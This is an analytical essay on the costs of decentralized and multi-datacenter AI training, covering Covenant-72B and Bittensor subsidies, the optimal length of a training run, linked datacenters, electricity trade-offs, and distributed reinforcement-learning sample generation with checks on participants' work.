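The eight-GPU servers that trained Covenant-72B have a market price, and someone who rents them will keep taking part only if

**expected value of rewards ≥ rent × GPU-hours + other costs + compensation for risk**

Some miners may accept a loss for a while, by mistake or to support the project, but then they pay part of the rent themselves. The server's owner receives the same amount whether the money comes from miners, token holders or a laboratory.

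A laboratory could also rent the same servers directly and put them all in one datacenter. It would pay the same market rent, or less with a bulk discount. This would avoid the waiting, the replica penalty and the unused updates, as well as the need to compensate dozens of miners for the risk that their tokens lose value before they can sell them.

Participants who own their GPUs, or rent them under an old contract at a low price, usually give up the market rent they could have earned elsewhere, so their computation is no cheaper. GPUs with no other customer are the exception, but there were few of these in the first half of 2026, when on-demand H100s had sold out.

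A token subsidy therefore leaves *p* in the cost formula unchanged for rented datacenter hardware, but it does raise money. Covenant AI could train a 72-billion-parameter model without first finding investors to pay for the computation, and the people who bought the tokens took on the risk instead.

A network can raise only a limited amount this way, though. Pine Analytics valued the miners' share of Bittensor's issuance at $148 million a year. At $9.52 an hour each, that would keep about 1,800 B200s running continuously, which together have the peak speed of roughly 4,000 H100s. Anthropic's New Carlisle site had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

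### Investors subsidize AI too

Bittensor's defenders reply that conventional AI companies also lose money on their customers. Gaspar writes that the criticism of Bittensor's subsidies also applies to AI laboratories funded by venture capital. Pine Analytics agrees that some of Chutes's specialized competitors use investors' money to keep prices low.

The comparison is fair for the prices users pay. But Together.ai's $0.88 per million text tokens may be below its cost, in which case Pine Analytics' calculation compares a full cost with a subsidized price. If Together.ai's customers covered only half of its costs, for example, its cost would be $1.76 per million tokens, more than the highest estimate for Chutes. Nobody outside these companies knows the correct figure, and the technology blog dshr (2026) notes that estimates of investors' subsidies for AI vary widely.

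Customers can also get a lower price in exchange for users' data. The venture investor Tunguz estimates that Meta discounts access to its models by about $1.24 per million text tokens this way. A competitor that doesn't want the data would have to charge more even if its computers were equally efficient.

The two kinds of subsidy differ in what the people paying for them can expect to get back. Investors in a company own part of its future profits, while TAO holders have no direct claim on what subnets earn. Some subnets, including Chutes, do use revenue to buy back their own tokens, which helps the holders of those tokens. Pine Analytics adds that companies like Uber and Amazon spent their years of losses building networks and products that customers found hard to leave. Chutes' customers can switch easily, since other providers offer the same open models through the same kind of interface.

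For training, investors' money matters much less to the comparison. On an owned GB200 cluster, 10¹⁸ useful FLOP cost $0.62. That figure covers hardware, buildings and electricity, so it does not depend on what the company charges its users or whether investors pay the bill. In 2026 the large cloud companies earned about $4.20 per GPU-hour on hardware that cost an owner about $2.02 per GPU-hour, so they do not appear to have distorted the comparison by renting out GPUs below cost.

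## What longer training runs cost

The cost formula gives the same total for 1,000 GPUs working for an hour as for one GPU working for 1,000 hours at the same hourly price, but the single GPU finishes about six weeks later. Small networks have to accept such delays because they cannot gather enough machines.

During a longer run, the hardware loses more value, engineers have to look after the run for longer, and the finished model starts earning money or being useful later. Developers who start later can also buy better chips and use better training methods. The full cost per hour already includes the hardware's loss of value, but the formula leaves out the rest.

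### The longest worthwhile run

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, calculated the longest a training run should last. They considered a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much training as possible by a certain date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training but means buying older chips.

Suppose the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous yearly rate *gH*. A run that starts *L* years before the deadline then performs an amount of computation proportional to

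*L* × e^(−*gH* × *L*).

The first factor rises as the run gets longer, and the second falls because the chips are older. The product is largest when *L* = 1/*gH*. Better algorithms (*gS*) and growing budgets (*gI*) also reward waiting, so their rates are added:

***T* = 1 / (*gH* + *gS* + *gI*)**

Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, algorithms improve 3-fold and spending grows 3.5-fold, the rates are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. They add up to 2.67, so *T* is 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months.

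The estimate of algorithmic progress has changed the most since 2022. Sevilla and colleagues used an efficiency gain of 1.72 times a year, based on older image-recognition research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year.

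Progress has probably sped up since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If the whole speedup came from algorithms, doubling the rate would raise algorithmic progress from 3 times a year to 9 times. This is a rough conversion, because more computing power also improves capabilities, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

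Spending seems to be growing more slowly than 3.5 times a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Part of that growth comes from better chips, which improve by a factor of 1.35 a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.35 gives spending growth of about 1.85 times a year.

| Estimate | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Longest run |
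|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, hardware only | 1.32 | – | – | 3.6 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, with algorithms | 1.32 | 1.72 | – | 14.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all three | 1.32 | 1.72 | 2.8 | 6.5 months |
| The example above | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 1.35 | 3 | – | 8.6 months |
| Late 2026, without spending | 1.35 | 9 | – | 4.8 months |
| Late 2026, all three | 1.35 | 9 | 1.85 | 3.9 months |

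METR's range for the speedup would put the second-to-last figure between 3.3 and 6.9 months. Hardware progress matters much less. GPU rents rose during 2026, so someone who waited to rent often got less computing power per dollar, but even with no hardware progress, the limit would rise only from 4.8 to 5.5 months.

Epoch AI left out spending because developers can add newly bought chips during a run. This is especially easy for decentralized networks, since new participants bring their own machines. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for runs that add chips partway through. With the late-2026 inputs, it gives 4.3 months instead of 3.9. The difference is small because the training method is largely fixed at the start.

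A slow first stage of training does not make the finished model entirely out of date, because developers can still apply some newer methods at the end. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that reinforcement learning, a later stage, teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after the first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

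### What a run loses by taking too long

The same model gives the cost of missing the best length. For a fixed budget and deadline, a run of length *L* gets this share of the useful FLOP that a run of the best length *T* would get:

(*L*/*T*) × e^(1 − *L*/*T*)

| Length of run | Share if the limit is 8.6 months | Share if the limit is 4.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% | 91% |
| 5 months | 88% | 100% |
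| 1 year | 94% | 56% |
| 2 years | 46% | 9% |
| 3.5 years | 10% | 0.4% |

Training for a few months too long adds little to the cost, while a run of several years wastes most of its budget. This applies to developers who buy their hardware. Sevilla and colleagues note that someone who rents a small part of the available capacity should instead start late and use many GPUs for a short time. A pooled cluster that rents its machines therefore saves nothing by running slowly, though it may have to when GPUs are sold out.

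The largest developers may already be training for as long as is useful. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs had become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and expected them to reach 8.6 months around May 2027. On that trend, runs would have passed 4.8 months in the second half of 2025. Developers who cannot usefully train for longer have to use more chips at once, at one site or several.

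### The size of a current frontier run

Most Claude models released in 2026, including models that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Kaplan's post as reported by Radar Digital. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and quotes Kaplan as saying that many models used "considerably less". A commenter there thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more.

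10²⁶ FLOP is a reasonable size for a frontier run today, but not an upper limit. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 had already exceeded it in February 2025.

A training run of 10²⁶ useful FLOP costs about $62 million on an owned GB200 cluster, at $0.62 per 10¹⁸ useful FLOP, and $214 million on rented H100s in a single datacenter. The lower figure is roughly consistent with what Anthropic has said about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that the model used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

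### How fast the largest network was

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Its estimate for a frontier datacenter was about 3 × 10²⁰, assuming 8-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization. At these speeds, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the network three and a half years and the datacenter four days.

Epoch AI's figure for Templar's speed cannot be right for the training of Covenant-72B. Training the model took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which a network that fast would have finished in six days. Epoch AI described the run as still in progress on December 29, 2025, so it lasted at least 108 days, and it lasted at most 150. The average speed was therefore 3.7 to 5.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 17 to 24 times less than Epoch AI's figure.

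Epoch AI's number is probably the chips' peak speed. An average of 24.4 participants were active, each with eight B200s, for a total of about 195 GPUs with a combined 8-bit peak of 8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Much of that capacity didn't contribute to training the model, because of low utilization, unused updates and gaps in the run.

Part of the delay arose between rounds. The final checkpoint in *Covenant-72B* is number 6,190. At just over 21 minutes each, that many rounds would take 91 days, which leaves 17 to 59 days unexplained. Interruptions are one likely reason. Early rounds may also have lasted longer, since Covenant AI shortened the computing window when participants found ways to work faster.

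| Hardware | FLOP per second | Time for Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 RTX 5090s at home | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 12 years | 2,500 years |
| Templar, from the run's dates | 3.7–5.1 × 10¹⁶ | 108–150 days | 62–86 years |
| Templar, Epoch AI's figure | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 6 days | 3.5 years |
| Frontier datacenter | 3 × 10²⁰ | 27 minutes | 4 days |

The table counts only arithmetic. The home cards do not have enough memory for either model, and no developer could train Covenant-72B in 27 minutes, because thousands of training steps must run one after another. Still, the datacenter is about 6,000 to 8,000 times as fast as Templar was in practice, while Epoch AI gives a factor of about 300.

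To perform 10²⁶ FLOP within 8.6 months, a network would have to be roughly 100 times as fast as Templar. At the same efficiency, it would need 1,500 to 2,000 servers with eight B200s each. An efficient model for that much computation has about 900 billion parameters, which take up 9 terabytes during training, so each replica would need at least seven servers. The network would still have more than 200 replicas, and in small experiments with ordinary DiLoCo, using even 128 wasted most of the computation. Adding machines therefore shortens a run less than proportionally.

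### When fewer people take part than planned

Covenant-72B also had to change its learning rate schedule because too few people took part. The learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters, normally rises at the start of training and then falls gradually. A high rate lets the model learn quickly, and a low one at the end lets the parameters settle. Developers choose this schedule in advance, based on how many steps they need to process all the text.

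With fewer participants, each round processes less text, so the same amount of text takes more steps. The learning rate would then have become very low while much of the text was still unprocessed. To prevent this, the organizers held the rate constant for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or at least 6.6 days) around the middle of the run before letting it fall again.

A run with the average of 16.9 contributors needs 18 percent more rounds than one with the maximum of 20. The organizers had aimed for at least 1.2 trillion tokens, but the final report lists about 1.1 trillion, which they warn is an estimate.

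A cluster's owner can have this problem after hardware failures, but usually knows how many machines will be available next month. The organizers of a project that depends on volunteers or on the price of a token don't know this, so they have to choose a schedule they can extend, stop with less training than planned, or pay for a reserve of participants.

### Who can afford to wait

For a company selling access to its models, delay can easily cost more than the computation. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion of profit a year, or about $2.7 million a day. If distributed training halved the $62 million compute bill, a delay of about 11 days would cancel the saving. The loss would be larger if a competitor released a better model in the meantime.

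Salary costs also rise with the length of the run. If five engineers, each paid an illustrative $20,000 a month, had looked after Covenant-72B for 150 days, they would have cost about $500,000 in salaries. A cluster of 1,000 B200s at 40 percent utilization could do the same training in six days, when the same engineers would cost about $20,000. The difference is a fifth to a third of the estimated $1.5 to 2.4 million that the participants' computing time cost.

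Delay matters less to people who aren't competing with anyone. A university group studying how models learn can publish its results a few months later without losing much, unless a student's funding runs out first. A public project building a model for a language that companies neglect may have no competitor, although the people who would use it still have to wait. Hobbyists don't pay themselves a salary, and many enjoy taking part. Small hobby runs are also fairly short. Sixteen RTX 5090s could train an efficient 3-billion-parameter model in about 10 days, or 12 to 17 with the replica penalty.

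However, a group that can afford to rent GPUs and is willing to wait can also postpone the run. The computation for Covenant-72B would cost about $1.0 million on H100s rented in one datacenter. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and rents stay the same, a group that waits a year could reach the same quality for about $340,000 and finish within days of starting. Such a group has more reason to start late than to train slowly. The same reasoning doesn't apply to owners of idle machines, because they can't save unused hours for later.

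Slow training also explains only a small part of Covenant-72B's lag behind the frontier. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark compares its performance with that of LLaMA 2, a model more than two years older. The training run accounts for at most five months of that gap. Most of the rest comes from how little computation the run used, less than a two-hundredth of that in a 10²⁶-FLOP run.

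## Datacenters linked by one owner

Few places can supply enough electricity for all the chips in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) quotes the chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility, who said that some sites could readily support 1 gigawatt but 5 would "take some work". In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt or need less electricity than it asked for.

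Several smaller sites are easier to connect, and their owner can still use them to train one model. This arrangement avoids most of the losses that make pooled clusters and volunteer networks expensive. One company controls all the machines, so it doesn't have to check work done by strangers. With dedicated fiber, the sites can synchronize after every step, as a single cluster does, so the statistical efficiency *s* stays at 1. The owner still has to pay for the fiber and for the time machines spend waiting for data to cross it.

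### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

To estimate both costs, Epoch AI designed a hypothetical training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is next to a gas power plant with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and a 4,800-kilometer fiber ring connects them. Together, the sites would hold 51,000 GB200 racks, or about 3.7 million GPUs, and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

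The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The design uses data parallelism across the sites. Each site gets a share of the batch proportional to its computing power, and the gradients travel around the ring in both directions.

Whether this works depends on how long each step takes compared with the exchange that follows it:

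1. Epoch AI assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds.
2. The gradients consist of 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, or about 1.15 petabits (million gigabits). At 6 petabits per second, sending them takes 190 milliseconds.
3. Light in fiber needs about 5 microseconds per kilometer, which adds 24 milliseconds for the whole ring.

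The exchange therefore takes about 4.5 percent as long as the computing. Even if the chips sit idle for all of it, a 100-day run takes less than five extra days.

This result depends on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs by assuming that the largest useful batch grows with the square root of the amount of text. Applying the same rule to DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, 63 million tokens, gives about 730 million tokens for the hypothetical run, which would shorten each step and raise the wait to about 7 percent. Faster links or some overlap between computing and communication could bring it back down.

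Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Epoch AI finds that a network with this capacity costs only $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber costs $6,700 per kilometer, for a total of roughly $290 million. Switches add $120 million.

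The estimate appears to leave out the optical modules that convert electrical signals to light at each end of a link. With 800 gigabits per channel, the 23 links would need about 345,000 modules. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would cost about $3.5 billion, over eight times as much as the rest of the network. The whole network would still cost only 1.6 percent as much as the buildings and racks.

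Despite the low cost of linking datacenters, Epoch AI expects companies to enlarge single campuses first. Long links can fail, the software becomes more complicated, and laying cable across several states takes many permits. A single campus could also support a future training method that needs much more communication. Crusoe, a datacenter builder, designed its 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks companies will keep using single sites up to about a gigawatt, and will prefer to split clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

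### What companies have linked

The clearest measurement comes from Nvidia, which trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs. It first used a single datacenter in Chicago, then split the same number of GPUs between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The round trip for a signal took 21 milliseconds. The split run was more than 96 percent as fast as the single-datacenter run, and utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent.

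Nvidia's software reduces traffic on the long link between datacenters by adding up the gradients in three stages. The GPUs in each datacenter first add up their gradients so that each GPU holds the local total for one slice of the model. They then exchange these totals with the other datacenter, and finally share the combined totals locally. The software also sends the data in chunks while the GPUs are still computing.

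A loss of 4 percent raises the cost per useful FLOP by about 4 percent. The 4 percent loss may not hold for much larger runs. Epoch AI's design has about 1,200 times as many GPUs, and shorter steps would leave less time to overlap the exchange with computation.

Google has split its largest training runs across datacenters for years. DCD, a datacenter news site, reported that Google trained Gemini Ultra, announced in 2023, at multiple sites. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes synchronous training on groups of 8,960 TPUs in several datacenters. The chips were computing 93.4 percent of the time, and about 4.5 percent of the steps were repeats or work that engineers later undid. About 89 percent of the time was therefore useful, close to the 90 percent that Meta achieved with Llama 3 in one cluster.

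That similarity is encouraging, but it does not show how much distance adds to the cost per useful FLOP. The team links the time not spent computing to hardware failures, and the repeated or undone steps to engineers debugging the model. It gives no figures for the same run at one site. Epoch AI suspects that the datacenters were two to four neighboring buildings.

Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used Decoupled DiLoCo, which synchronizes much less often and so doesn't need dedicated fiber, but the replicas may again learn less from each FLOP.

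Microsoft has connected its Fairwater datacenters in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Priyadarshini (2025) in *Microsoft Unveils Its Most Ambitious AI Infrastructure Yet*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space available at one facility. The company's dedicated AI network uses some new fiber and some that it bought years ago. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes a network of sites that all support one training job.

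Microsoft has not published how fast a training job runs across its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, but Microsoft finished the Wisconsin site only in June 2026, according to the Russian technology publication ServerNews (2026). A run using both at full size could hardly have started before then.

TechInformed reports that OpenAI is one of the network's main users. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported that OpenAI and Microsoft planned to connect several very large campuses and train across the country. OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed training a model this way.

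Smaller companies can now rent linked datacenters too. In October 2026 WhiteFiber began selling access to two sites 83 kilometers apart as one cluster. Lagonsin (2026) presents this as a response to shortages of power, land and permits in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. The connection carries 136 terabits per second, enough for the two sites to exchange the 16-bit gradients of a 1-trillion-parameter model in about an eighth of a second. Haim, who works for the network's supplier, DriveNets, writes in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that training was almost as fast as at one site, but gives no numbers.

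### Can cheaper power repay the loss?

A company could split a run to reach cheaper electricity, but the saving is small because electricity makes up only 14 cents of the $2.02 that a GPU-hour costs the owner of a GB200 cluster. If distance reduces efficiency by 5 percent, each GPU-hour must cost 5 percent less, or about 10 cents, for the split run to break even. That would require a 72 percent discount on electricity, from 8.3 to about 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

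The network adds to the amount that cheap power must repay. If *l* is the share of efficiency lost, *p* the full cost of a GPU-hour, *n* the network's cost per GPU-hour and *e* the normal cost of electricity per GPU-hour, then

**break-even power discount = (*l* × *p* + *n*) / *e***

Epoch AI's $410 million network costs about $112 per GPU. At a yearly charge of 24 percent, the rate used for datacenter hardware, that is 0.3 cents per GPU-hour, or 2.9 cents with the optical modules included.

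| Efficiency lost | Discount needed without network costs | With Epoch AI's network | With optical modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29% | 31% | 49% |
| 4%, as in Nvidia's test | 58% | 60% | 78% |
| 5% | 72% | 74% | 93% |
| 7% | more than 100% | more than 100% | more than 100% |

Even free electricity would not make up for losing 7 percent of the GPUs' work. Cheap electricity offsets less of the loss during a GPU shortage, when GPU time is worth more. If the company could rent out each GPU for $4.20 an hour, losing 5 percent of its work would cost 21 cents an hour, one and a half times the electricity bill.

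The same numbers help explain why companies enlarge single campuses. A 5 percent loss from splitting a run costs as much as paying 76 percent more for electricity at one site. Keeping the run at one site can therefore be cheaper even if the developer uses expensive power from its own gas turbines, as xAI and Meta did for the first stages of their large campuses.

The spare generating capacity in Epoch AI's design may not be cheap. The plant with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, produces only 2 percent of what it could in a year because it runs only when demand peaks. Such plants are usually idle because their electricity is expensive, and Epoch AI does not estimate what that electricity would cost. It uses the plants only to indicate where power might be available.

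With Nvidia's 4 percent loss and ordinary electricity prices, 10¹⁸ useful FLOP would cost $0.65 to $0.66 at linked datacenters, compared with $0.62 in one hyperscale cluster. No other distributed arrangement comes as close to the hyperscale cost when the full cost of the hardware is counted.

### What earlier power is worth

Getting power sooner can be worth far more than getting it cheaply. In 2026 the large cloud companies earned $17 to 18 million a year per megawatt from hardware that cost an owner about $8.5 million a year. A gigawatt therefore earned about $9 billion a year more than it cost, or $750 million a month. At these prices, opening a gigawatt site one month earlier is worth more than its electricity bill for a whole year, which was about $590 million.

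Opening sooner can easily justify some lost efficiency. Losing 5 percent of a gigawatt's computing work costs about $875 million a year at market rents, or $4.4 billion over five years. The company makes that up if the smaller sites open about six months before a single large one could. Splitting could plausibly save six months, since grid requests take more than four years. The break-even time may be shorter, because the loss applies only when the sites train together. Distance has little effect when they serve customers or run separate experiments.

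However, the $9 billion depends on the shortage. If rents fell close to the owner's cost, opening early would bring in little extra money. A company that waits can also buy better chips.

Waiting is most expensive for a company that has already bought its hardware. GPUs for a gigawatt site cost about $525 million a month in lost value and investors' returns, whether or not they have electricity. If one campus can't power them all, moving some to another site is almost certainly better than leaving them in storage.

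### Training on surplus electricity

Datacenters can also get power sooner by agreeing to use less when the grid is under strain. Epoch AI cites an estimate that existing American grids could supply 76 gigawatts to new datacenters if the datacenters cut their use for about 22 hours a year. For a GB200 cluster, 22 idle hours a year would add about half a cent to the cost of each remaining GPU-hour. A run split across regions could continue at the other sites while one site cuts its use, especially with a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo that tolerates missing replicas.

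Using only surplus electricity is a very different proposition. Solar and wind farms sometimes produce more than the grid can take, and operators then curtail them, which means that they make the farms produce less. A datacenter might get this power for nothing, but only for part of the day, while the cost of its hardware and buildings continues around the clock. Without electricity, a GPU-hour costs $1.88, and the hours of computing have to pay for the idle ones:

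| Hours of free power per day | Cost per GPU-hour of computing |
|---|---|
| 24 | $1.88 |
| 22 | $2.05 |
| 16 | $2.82 |
| 12 | $3.76 |
| 8 | $5.64 |

An ordinary cluster costs $2.02, so free power would have to be available for more than 22 hours a day for the datacenter to compete on cost. If it were available for only 12 hours, the grid operator would have to pay the datacenter about $1 for every kilowatt-hour it used. Building a second site that runs while the first is idle does not help, because the company then buys twice as many chips for the same amount of work.

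Old chips suit this arrangement better. If a GPU has no resale value, the main fixed cost is its place in the building, about 38 cents an hour. Free power then has to be available about 17.5 hours a day to beat running continuously at the normal electricity price. Solar panels can't provide that without batteries. Customers were also still paying well for four-year-old GPUs in 2026.

Idle chips are a more promising resource than surplus electricity. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) reports that Google is researching how to train on unused capacity across its datacenters. When a chip has power available but would otherwise sit idle, running it for an extra hour costs little more than 14 cents of electricity, so even a run that wastes half its computation can be worthwhile.

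#### The energy estimates in *PowerScale*

*PowerScale* (Mehboob, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for sites whose available power differs and can change during a run. The system groups nearby sites with similar amounts of power. Sites within a group wait for one another and average their updates, while each group sends its combined update to a central server without waiting for the other groups. These long-distance exchanges become less frequent as the model changes less.

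In a simulation of 100 sites, this method used 3.9 times less energy than having every site report to the central server in each round. It also used 2.4 times less than PowerTrip, an earlier system that chooses which sites take part, and trained the model in nearly the same time. Letting the groups proceed without waiting for each other cut energy use by 32 percent.

Mehboob and colleagues calculated this electricity use instead of metering it. They assumed that chips draw 30 percent as much power while communicating as while computing, and 15 percent as much while idle. Their main test used an image classifier with about 11 million parameters. Each update to a model that size would take up roughly 45 megabytes, but the simulation set the update size at 1.5 gigabytes. It also placed sites up to 10,000 miles from the server.

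In these settings, the simplest method spent roughly four-fifths of its energy on communicating and waiting, assuming computing used about the same energy in both cases. By contrast, Nvidia's two datacenters lost only 4 percent of their speed, so a better pattern of exchanges could save them very little. On a small text model, where communication mattered less, PowerScale's advantage over the simplest method fell from 3.9 to 1.65 times.

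Cutting a GB200 cluster's electricity bill by a factor of 2.4 would save only about 8 cents per GPU-hour, or 4 percent of the total cost. The simulated sites had only 55 percent of their full power on average. If real GPUs stood idle the other 45 percent of the time, hardware and buildings would cost $3.42 per hour of computing instead of $1.88, an increase almost 20 times as large as the electricity saving.

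## Generating reinforcement-learning samples on scattered machines

Pretraining is hard to distribute because every replica has to learn from the others. Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to teach a model to solve problems, is much easier to spread out. It repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several attempts, which researchers call rollouts, at each of many problems.
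2. A program scores the attempts, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on a piece of code.
3. The optimizer updates the parameters, also known as weights, to make the better attempts more likely.

Only the third step needs a tightly connected cluster. A machine that generates attempts needs the current weights and a list of problems. It sends back text and scores and never has to wait for another machine's attempts.

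### Why generating takes most of the time

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights from memory. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each has 64 gigabytes of weights, which an H100 takes about 19 milliseconds to read. The arithmetic takes less than 0.07 milliseconds. Generating about 300 answers at once would make the two times roughly equal, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for all the answers. But each unfinished answer also takes up memory, and the number in progress falls as the short ones finish.

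The update processes all the tokens of a finished answer together, so it uses the chip's arithmetic speed much better than generation does. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLBoost* that generation took up to 73 percent of each step when the same GPUs also ran the updates.

In the simplest arrangement, the generating machines stop after each batch and wait for new weights. Asynchronous training avoids this wait by letting them continue with weights that are a few steps old. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found no visible harm from delays of up to four steps. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen et al., 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model and got results within about 5 percent of synchronous training with delays of up to six steps, but training broke down when the limit was raised to eleven.

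### The cost of a split run

Suppose generating makes up a share *g* of the bill in a single cluster, and scattered machines produce a usable attempt at *q* times the cluster's cost. If the updates stay in the cluster, then

**cost relative to a single cluster = 1 − *g* + *g* × *q***

Waiting, repeated work and checking all raise *q*. With *g* at 0.73, halving the cost of generating samples saves 37 percent of the total cost, and using free machines to generate them would save at most 73 percent.

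Peak arithmetic speed is a poor guide to *q* because memory speed usually limits generation. This favors consumer cards, which have fast memory for their price. In May 2026, Song and colleagues found RTX 5090s for 35 cents an hour on vast.ai, a marketplace for renting other people's GPUs.

| Machine | Price per hour | Updating: cost of 10¹⁸ useful FLOP | Generating: hourly cost per TB/s of memory speed |
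|---|---|---|---|
| Idle RTX 5090, American household | $0.15 | $0.49 | $0.08 |
| RTX 5090, rented | $0.35 | $1.16 | $0.19 |
| GB200, owned | $2.02 | $0.62 | $0.25 |
| H100, rented in October 2026 | $2.74 | $2.14 | $0.82 |

A rented RTX 5090 costs almost twice as much as an owned GB200 for updating the model, but about a quarter less for generating answers. This assumes the model fits on one card with enough room to generate many answers at once. A 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter needs at least three RTX 5090s, so the slow connections between them become a problem again.

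### Sending out new weights

After an update, every machine that generates samples needs the new weights. In the INTELLECT-2 run, the weights were 62 gigabytes and took an average of 14 minutes to reach participants through relay servers. If traffic cost 5 cents per gigabyte, sending them to one participant once would cost $3.10, as much as renting an RTX 5090 for almost nine hours. A project therefore has to use a provider that doesn't charge for traffic, or send much less data.

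Slow delivery also means that the project needs more machines. Song and colleagues give a rule for keeping the updating cluster busy. If each update takes *T* seconds and uses *R* attempts, the cluster sends new weights every *k* updates, and delivery takes *B* seconds, then

**attempts needed per second = *k* × *R* / (*k* × *T* − *B*)**

In the tests, an update took about 1,640 seconds and delivering the new weights took 1,437. Sending weights every two updates therefore requires 78 percent more generating capacity than instant delivery would. Sending them every three updates requires 41 percent more, but the attempts then come from older weights. The rule can overstate the capacity needed, since machines that receive the weights early can start before the others.

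*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this traffic by sending only the changed values and their positions. Each reinforcement-learning step changes the weights so little that, after rounding to 16 bits, only about 1 percent of them differ. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the method shrank the transfer 79-fold, to 202 megabytes, and the receiving machines still got exactly the same weights. If it worked equally well in Song and colleagues' setup, delivery would take less than a minute and require almost no extra machines.

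### Discarded attempts

The usual training method compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from the many attempts in groups where all succeed or all fail. The INTELLECT-2 software discarded such groups and requested new ones until it had a full batch.

A single cluster has to discard these attempts too, so they raise *g* rather than *q*. As problems get harder and successes rarer, generation accounts for a larger share of the total cost, and cheap generating machines become more valuable. Attempts that arrive too late, however, are a cost of distribution, because a fast network would have delivered most of them in time.

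### Checking attempts with TOPLOC

A participant could save money by generating answers with a smaller or less precise model. INTELLECT-2 used TOPLOC to detect this. While generating an answer, the participant's machine records a short fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens. A trusted validator then runs the finished answer through the correct model and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small differences between GPUs.

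The validator can process the whole answer at once instead of token by token, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generating. Recording the fingerprints slows generation by about 1 percent. At that speed, checking every attempt would give a redundancy factor *r* of about 1.02, compared with 2 or more for repeating the work. INTELLECT-2's validators checked a random sample, which took even less compute.

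Other checks flag answers that end suspiciously early or contain tokens the correct model would rarely choose. The software also assigns the problems, so participants can't pick easy ones. Scores seem less well protected, because the participants' machines run the generated code and the validators check that reported scores fall within a permitted range. A false score within that range could presumably pass unless somebody scored the answer again, which takes little compute for a mathematical answer but more for a long programming task.

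### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Anyone could contribute machines to generate samples, while Prime Intellect ran the model updates on a trusted cluster. More than 800 nodes took part, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025, Epoch AI still considered it the largest decentralized reinforcement-learning run.

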